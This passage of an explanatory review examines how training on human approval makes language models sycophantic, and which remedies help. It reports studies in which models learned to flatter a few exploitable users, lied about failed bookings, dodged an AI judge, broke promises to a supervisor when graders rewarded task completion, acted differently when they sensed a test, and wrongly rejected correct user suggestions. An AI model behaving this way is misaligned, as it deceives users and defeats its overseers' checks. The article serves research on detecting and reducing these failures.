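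The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users now rewarded harmful validation, and the rest rewarded sound advice. A short description of each user gave some hint of which kind they were. The assistant learned to give harmful validation to the users who rewarded it and sound advice to the others.

An assistant that can recognise the 2% of users who like flattery can flatter only them and still please the other 98%. If it had to treat everyone alike, flattery would annoy far more users than it pleased, and training would discourage it. The small average margins in the feedback datasets therefore do not rule out a strong effect on a few users, provided that something in the conversation identifies them.

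This also makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users receive bad advice, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of including none of theirs. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started discouraging users from booking at all, which the judge was less likely to detect.

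How well these results apply to real products is uncertain, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made some users easy to win over. They describe the setting with risky choices as unrealistic. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now old and weak. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of users whose approval is a poor guide to quality, but not how large that group is among real users.

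Another reason to distinguish first-party from independent raters is that a model usually has more information about first-party raters. It normally has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. A user's messages reveal a good deal about that user, so the model can learn to adapt its answers to the person rating them. The same is true of annotators who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

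Later results from a real product were milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes the system built on "love" reactions, reports that training on predicted reactions increased actual ones by 28% in live tests. It also reports that the model could exploit this reward, so the researchers had to balance it against other goals. The increase confirms that training on approval raises approval, but it doesn't show whether the model agreed with users more often when it shouldn't have.

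### Public votes as a target

A place on a public leaderboard can attract customers, so developers have a reason to train for votes as well as for their own users' ratings. A developer can also apply best-of-N to whole models, without training on the votes, by entering several versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Meta's Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, placing it second. But the score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. The Arena version tended to write long, enthusiastic answers with many emoji.

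Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement and said that the company tries out many custom variants. Arena's operators replied that Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons, changed their rules, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd.

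The dispute shows that tuning a model for voters can greatly improve its rank, but it provides little evidence about the effect of agreeing with users. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a model starts to show unwarranted agreement in 10% of its comparisons, against rivals that correct the user, and its win rate in those comparisons rises from 50% to 55%. Its overall win rate rises from 50% to 50.5%, which is worth about 3.5 points. Even if it won 74% of those comparisons, the rough estimate for agreement with invalid moral claims on Arena, it would gain only about 17 points. Length, enthusiasm and formatting can affect nearly every comparison, so they more likely explain most of Maverick's advantage.

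### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

Agreeing with people is only one way to earn their approval. Training could also teach a model a more general tendency to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests on its code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this tendency reward-seeking.

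In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt shows that a grader rewards even ones. The model gives an even number, whereas a sycophantic model would have done what the user asked.

A fixed habit of agreeing and a tendency to seek reward look the same when users are the graders and reward agreement. If a new grader rewarded blunt correction, a model with the fixed habit would keep agreeing, at least until further training changed the habit. A reward-seeking model with information about the new grader would start correcting people straight away, including some who were right.

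To measure reward-seeking, the researchers had to separate what the grader rewards from what other people want. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, from which it learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of code with single quotation marks in the first copy − share in the second copy.

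A positive gap means the copies followed the grader's preferences more than the users'. The documents had to describe both, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might treat them as the users' preferences too.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether its preference conflicted with what users wanted, what OpenAI's leadership wanted or what a fictional European law required. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, and results on the other two were mixed.

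Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. In the other, they described the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

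| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading ones that said the grader rewards finishing the task. So that belief didn't create the dishonesty. The opposite belief nearly removed it, even though those documents also said that OpenAI's leaders preferred the task to be finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

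Models that have learned to cheat on coding tests also showed larger gaps. For one coding preference, the average grader gap was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained in a way that rewarded cheating. A similar change to another model, Kimi K2.5, raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points.

The method gave mixed results when Højmark and colleagues tested it on a model they had deliberately trained to please users. It identified users as the model's target on short programming tasks, but showed a slight lean towards the grader on three other tests. The researchers attribute this lean to the model, which already favoured graders and had learned its new role poorly. The finding about o3 is also limited, because it comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks.

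The study did not measure human ratings, so it is not evidence that people prefer validation. It is relevant because removing that preference from the ratings might not be enough. A model could learn that its current graders like correction, and then correct users only when it predicts that its response will be graded that way.

### What developers report about newer models

Developers' published figures suggest that sycophancy has fallen since GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for gpt-5-main (64% lower) and 4 for gpt-5-thinking (72% lower), where a lower score means less sycophancy. OpenAI has since replaced both newer models. The page doesn't specify the version of GPT-4o, so the baseline may not be the version that OpenAI withdrew.

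In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a similar improvement qualitatively, calling sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, since a model can also become too discouraging. Each developer uses its own tests, so these results can show progress within one company's models but can't be used to rank them against another company's.

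Good scores are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from the automated behaviour audit, an AI judge found signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If awareness makes the model more candid, an audit would understate how often it flatters ordinary users.

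OpenAI also tests for this. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. The card also warns that not observing a failure in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

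## What reduces the bias, and what does it cost?

Developers rarely publish enough to show which change made a model less sycophantic, so experiments that test one remedy at a time are more informative. Researchers have tried changing how people rate answers, correcting the reward model's scores, adding training examples, and using an AI to rate answers instead of people, but each remedy leaves at least one cause of the bias in place.

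### Better conditions for raters

The simplest change is to have each pair of responses rated by someone who did not write the prompt. That rater doesn't get the pleasure of being agreed with, which is part of the reason to expect independent ratings to produce less sycophantic models. But this conjecture is untested, and a rater who also believes the myth that people use only 10% of their brains may still pick the answer that endorses it.

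Experts are less likely to share a misconception, and other raters do better if they can look things up. The crowdworkers who judged the 266 misconceptions were told not to check facts elsewhere, and they would probably have made fewer mistakes on the harder ones if they had been allowed to. Expert ratings cost more and take longer, which matters when a reward model needs tens of thousands of comparisons. Expertise also helps little with questions like whether to forgive a sister, and an expert who feels sorry for the user can still choose the gentler answer.

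A rating form could also ask whether the user's claim is true before asking which answer is better. A rater who has just marked the brain claim as false would have to contradict that judgement to prefer the answer that endorses it. Koehler's experiments offer some support for this, since the science students' beliefs affected their general judgements of a study more than their specific ones.

The form would also help the developer understand why raters choose agreement. Raters who mark the claim as true share the user's mistake, while those who mark it as false and still choose the warm answer are probably siding with the user or responding to the answer's style. The form still needs to be tested directly, and it can't help a rater who confidently marks the myth as true.

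### Rating after the consequences are known

Raters could also wait until they know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with shopping advice. When users rate a chat straight away, they have to guess what will follow from it:

immediate rating ≈ average benefit over the outcomes that the user expects

hindsight rating ≈ average benefit over the outcomes that are likely to happen

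An assistant can raise its immediate rating by making the user too hopeful. To prevent this, the researchers had a second model simulate the outcome of the user's decision, and they showed the rater that outcome before collecting the rating. The second model is not given what the assistant told the user. Its predictions may be wrong, but the assistant cannot influence the errors, so raising false hopes does not improve its rating.

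The researchers trained small Llama chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, with a larger Llama model playing the customer. When the customer rated each chat immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. In one example, a chatbot trained with immediate ratings claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although neither did. A chatbot trained with hindsight ratings said that none of the products had it.

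They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked a chatbot about products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy one. All participants rated the chatbot, then rated it again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
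|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8.

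In the first row, hindsight training lowered the immediate rating by only 0.05 points, so honesty barely reduced user approval in this setting. People gave nearly the same score to a chatbot that misled them and one that helped them, so an immediate rating is a poor indicator of whether a chatbot was helpful.

This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but an AI supplied all the ratings used in training, so the study did not test training on people's own hindsight ratings. The misleading chatbot also raised false hopes about products, which is different from agreeing with a user's existing belief. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the hindsight model did slightly better, scoring 0.667, compared with 0.700 for the model trained on immediate ratings and 0.685 before either kind of training.

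Hindsight should help most with code, bookings and purchases, and least with beliefs such as the brain myth, which may never have visible consequences. Personal conflicts are also difficult, because sycophantic advice can shape how the user interprets what happens next. A user who follows an assistant's advice not to apologise may take the other person's anger as proof that the advice was right.

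### Balancing the data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that developers audit the collected ratings by the validity of the user's claim, the topic and the user's openness to criticism, then reweight them so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correction. They also recommend more representative groups of raters.

Reweighting can remove a misleading pattern from otherwise accurate ratings. In the earlier example of 1,000 mixed pairs, raters preferred the agreeing response 800 times because the user was right in those cases. If the developer counts each of the other 200 pairs four times, the agreeing response wins 800 times and loses 800 times, so agreement no longer predicts which response wins.

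Reweighting does not correct the raters' own bias. If they choose the agreeing answer in 55% of the pairs where the user is wrong, the same reweighting lowers the agreeing answers' overall share of wins from 91% to about 78%, but it also quadruples the weight of the 110 pairs in which they chose wrongly. This could be a serious problem with Arena's votes on invalid moral claims, where voters seemed to favour agreement most strongly. An audit should therefore come first, so that the developer can send doubtful pairs to new raters before increasing those pairs' weight.

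Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on reweighted data, so the benefit of reweighting is unknown. The validity labels would probably come from an AI judge, which could repeat a user's misconception. Balanced labels may also miss the cause of the bias, as they did in the OLMo 3 data.

### Penalising agreement in the reward

A developer can leave the ratings alone and correct the reward model's scores. Papadatos and Freedman did this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity while it processes a response. They trained it on about 400 examples labelled as sycophantic or not. The probe gives each response a sycophancy score S, and the corrected reward is

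corrected reward = original reward − λ × S,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. They chose λ so that, across different responses to the same poem, the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward.

One test compared Starling-LM's feedback on poems with the feedback it gave when the user stated no opinion. The feedback was more positive for 70% of poems when the user said they liked the poem, but for only 7% when the user said they disliked it. This gap of 63 percentage points would be about zero if the model ignored the user's opinion. Choosing the best response from a larger set widened the gap when the original UltraRM reward was used to rank the responses, but narrowed it when the corrected reward was used.

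The test used only best-of-N and did not measure whether the feedback became more useful. Because reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself, the assistant could learn to write sycophantic responses that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle and that the method needs access to the reward model's internal activity.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives how large a penalty has to be. It looks for the smallest change to ordinary training that stops agreement with false claims from rising above its starting level. The answer is to subtract λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false claim, where

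λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)).

Here β is the strength of training, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. The maximum makes the penalty zero if training would not have increased agreement.

In the brain example, training at strength 5 raised agreement from 30% to 54%. The ratio m₁ / m₀ was 2.73, so the penalty is ln(2.73) / 5 ≈ 0.20, which exactly cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. The penalty is 0.20 at any strength because all agreeing answers had the same reward, and so did all corrections.

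When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty can depend on the strength. In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored 1, while 5% of corrections scored 3 and the rest scored 0. The right penalty there is 0.33 at strength 1 and zero at strength 2, where the corrections that scored 3 already outweigh the agreeing answers. Subtracting the full gap between the two averages, 0.85, would be too much in both cases.

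The penalty changes only the balance between agreement and correction. Among corrections, training still favours clear answers over rambling ones as strongly as it would without the penalty. But the penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy the model had before this stage. A developer who wants less than 30% agreement with the brain myth needs a larger penalty, such as 0.40, which at strength 5 would reduce agreement to 14%.

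Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work for new prompts, so the paper also derives a less precise single penalty for all false claims. Suppose a model initially agrees with each of two myths 30% of the time. The first myth has a reward gap of 0.40 and the second has none. At strength 5, a shared penalty of about 0.24 keeps average agreement at 30%, but the model agrees with the first myth 49% of the time and the second 11%.

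Both methods need a reliable way to detect agreement. An answer that offers ten exercises for unlocking the other 90% of the brain never explicitly agrees that people use only 10% of it, so a crude detector would miss it, and training would then favour answers like it. The paper suggests using an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe, but warns that training a model against any of these risks teaching it to exploit the detector's mistakes.

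They also need to know which claims are false. When Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe only on questions of opinion, it classified all agreement as sycophantic. They had to add film reviews with known labels, marking agreement as sycophantic only when the user had misjudged the review. Mistakenly applying the minimal penalty to a true claim discourages warranted agreement. With no reward gap and a penalty of 0.20, training at strength 5 would reduce a model's rate of agreement with the claim from 90% to 77%.

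This limits what a penalty can achieve. Where a developer can reliably identify false claims, rewarding accuracy directly may be simpler. Where nobody can identify them, as in many personal conflicts, the minimal penalty can't be applied. The paper does not test its penalty by training a model, although Papadatos and Freedman's result suggests a shared penalty can work.

### Adding examples of good disagreement

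*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to use artificial examples to teach a model that a claim's truth does not depend on the user's opinion. The researchers used the labels in 17 public datasets to create true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, then trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to give the correct verdict either way.

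The trained models repeated users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research between 4.7% and 10.0% less often, but Papadatos and Freedman point out that the improvement did not extend to the political and philosophical questions. The larger models also stopped endorsing absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when a user agreed with the sums. The smallest model got worse and endorsed them every time.

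The researchers removed examples whose claims the model could not already judge correctly. On those examples, the model could not distinguish the correct verdict from a random one, so it could not learn that the user's opinion was irrelevant. One 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on the sums with this filter but behaved erratically without it. The remedy therefore makes a model use knowledge it already has, and can't correct a misconception that the model shares with the user.

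Newer methods use more realistic conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't.

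Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships in which users applied the kinds of pressure it had found, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in tests on relationship advice, and improved on other topics too.

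The new examples may explain only part of this improvement, because Anthropic changed other things between the two models and has no version trained without the examples. In the test, each model also continued real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, and this selection can make the older models look worse than they usually are.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to reason before accepting or rejecting a user's view. The method, SMART, explores several lines of reasoning and rewards each step by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 57.8% of questions correctly without pressure and 13.2% when a user challenged its answers. After training, it answered 59.6% correctly under the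 same pressure. Just telling models to think step by step made little difference and sometimes made them more sycophantic.

None of these methods change the human ratings. If a developer adds good examples and then trains on ratings that favour validation, the later training can undo some of the examples' effect.

### Replacing human raters with AI

An AI judge has no self-image to protect, and it can apply written criteria to millions of responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces the problem to people's preferences, so it treats its results as support for feedback based on explicit rules. In one encouraging case, Papadatos and Freedman used Starling-RM, a reward model trained entirely on AI preferences, to choose among responses, and sycophancy fell even without their penalty. They suggest that this may be because the reward model lacked direct human bias, or because it was too small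 to learn to favour sycophancy.

However, an AI judge can acquire the same bias from its instructions, as happened in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with grading guides. They picked their 20 values from 3,602 that appear in real conversations with AI and asked Claude Opus to write the guides without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness still rewarded responses that "validate their views" and marked down those that "challenge the user's position".

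Emphasising the selected values instead of their opposites raised unwarranted agreement by 2.95 percentage points on average, and by 5.98 points for supportiveness. About a third of the average difference arose because emphasising the opposite values reduced agreement below that of a model with a neutral judge.

Because the researchers chose the values to demonstrate the effect, the experiment shows that kind-sounding instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but not that they usually do. It also suggests that, as a precaution, developers can change "validate their views" to "acknowledge their feelings" in a grading guide, which is much easier than changing the tastes of thousands of raters.

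Rewriting the guide may not be enough. AI judges strongly preferred flattering rewrites in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and AI preferences made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers. A developer who switches to AI judges needs to test them on mixed pairs, as they would human raters.

Better ratings also don't control what information an assistant later receives about a user. In the same project, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's question. Unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the grading guides. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers suggest leaving out such profiles when a question calls for factual correction, which would make the assistant less personalized.

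### Needless disagreement

A model can also score well on sycophancy tests by ignoring users' suggestions. Beigi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. A user then suggested the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". The table shows how often each model accepted the suggestion.

| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
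| Trained on Wei and colleagues' kind of examples | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Rewarded for correct final answers | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

Step-by-step prompting barely changed sycophancy, so the first row is the closest comparison to an untreated model. Compared with that row, the artificial examples reduced acceptance of correct suggestions by 27 to 40 percentage points.

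The design of those examples probably explains this. Wei and colleagues kept only claims the model could already judge, so their data contained no cases where the user knew something the model didn't. A model could get every example right by ignoring the user.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small open models dropped a correct answer when the user merely objected, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when given real evidence. Training the models to resist objections worked in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 it made the models worse at using evidence.

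On a fact-checking dataset, for example, Llama 3.1 gave in to objections 32.9 points less often after this training, but its use of evidence fell by 53.7 points. On questions about obscure people and works, however, the same model gave in 41.9 points less often and used evidence 9.6 points more often. Training for both resistance to objections and use of evidence helped, but the two did not both improve in seven of the 16 combinations.

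Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four commercial models on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. In half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct, so some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy was a failure to accept correct answers.

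When the researchers told individual models not to be sycophantic, in instructions that mentioned only the user, the models deferred less to users but also made less use of trustworthy sources. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models). Because they occurred within individual models, they can't be explained simply by one model being more confident in its answers than another.

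Shapira and colleagues argue that models are sycophantic about facts largely because they give the user's word too much weight as evidence. They found that models deferred to a user's mistake about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. If this is right, cleaner ratings may reduce sycophancy less on factual questions than in praise and personal advice, because models may defer on facts for reasons other than user approval.

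Making an assistant resist all objections more, whether or not they are correct, reduces its mistakes only when most objections are wrong. Suppose an assistant used to accept 70% of all objections, good or bad, and now accepts 35%. If 20 out of 100 objections are correct, its mistakes (accepting wrong objections or rejecting correct ones) fall from 62 to 41. If 60 are correct, they rise from 46 to 53. A sycophancy test should therefore include users who are right.

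### Warmth and the wishes of users

Anthropic has described a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy in its models. It gave three models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, and measured how often they changed course appropriately. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

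The 10% overstates the problem because Anthropic had not selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. Opus 4.5 also did well in an audit where another model acted out difficult conversations from the start. All three models are now out of date, but in this case a developer deliberately accepted less correction because users found a more corrective model unpleasant.

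Lower ratings are also a commercial cost. People in Naveed and Fain's experiment rated the accuracy-first assistant lower on satisfaction and trust, and the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew had done well in user tests. A company whose assistant corrects users more often may lose some of them to a competitor whose assistant doesn't. The shopping experiment is an exception, but its users had no belief or decision of their own to defend.

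Developers also have a principled reason to leave part of the preference alone. Serving people well includes speaking to them the way they want, and many people want encouragement when they are grieving, ashamed or just starting to learn something. Raters who choose the gentler of two accurate answers are reporting a real benefit. If developers treated that choice as an error, they would be imposing their own preferences about tone on users.

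A developer can keep the supportive tone and change the content. Li and colleagues recommend giving user satisfaction less weight only when it conflicts with appropriate correction, which leaves supportive behaviour in place elsewhere. Anthropic's results suggest that models can do this. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Anthropic thinks this is partly because newer models are better at acknowledging users' beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them.

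In a milder case, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 explained that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Tone and content are harder to separate in training than in a single reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher which found that training models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This can happen when a grading guide equates supporting people with endorsing their views, as the guide for supportiveness did.

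A kinder tone may not recover the ratings an assistant loses by correcting users, since a warmer style did not significantly raise ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Some users want a particular verdict as well as a gentle manner. If someone has quit a job and hopes to hear that it was the right decision, but the honest answer is no, the developer has to accept a lower rating or give up the correction, however kindly the assistant responds.
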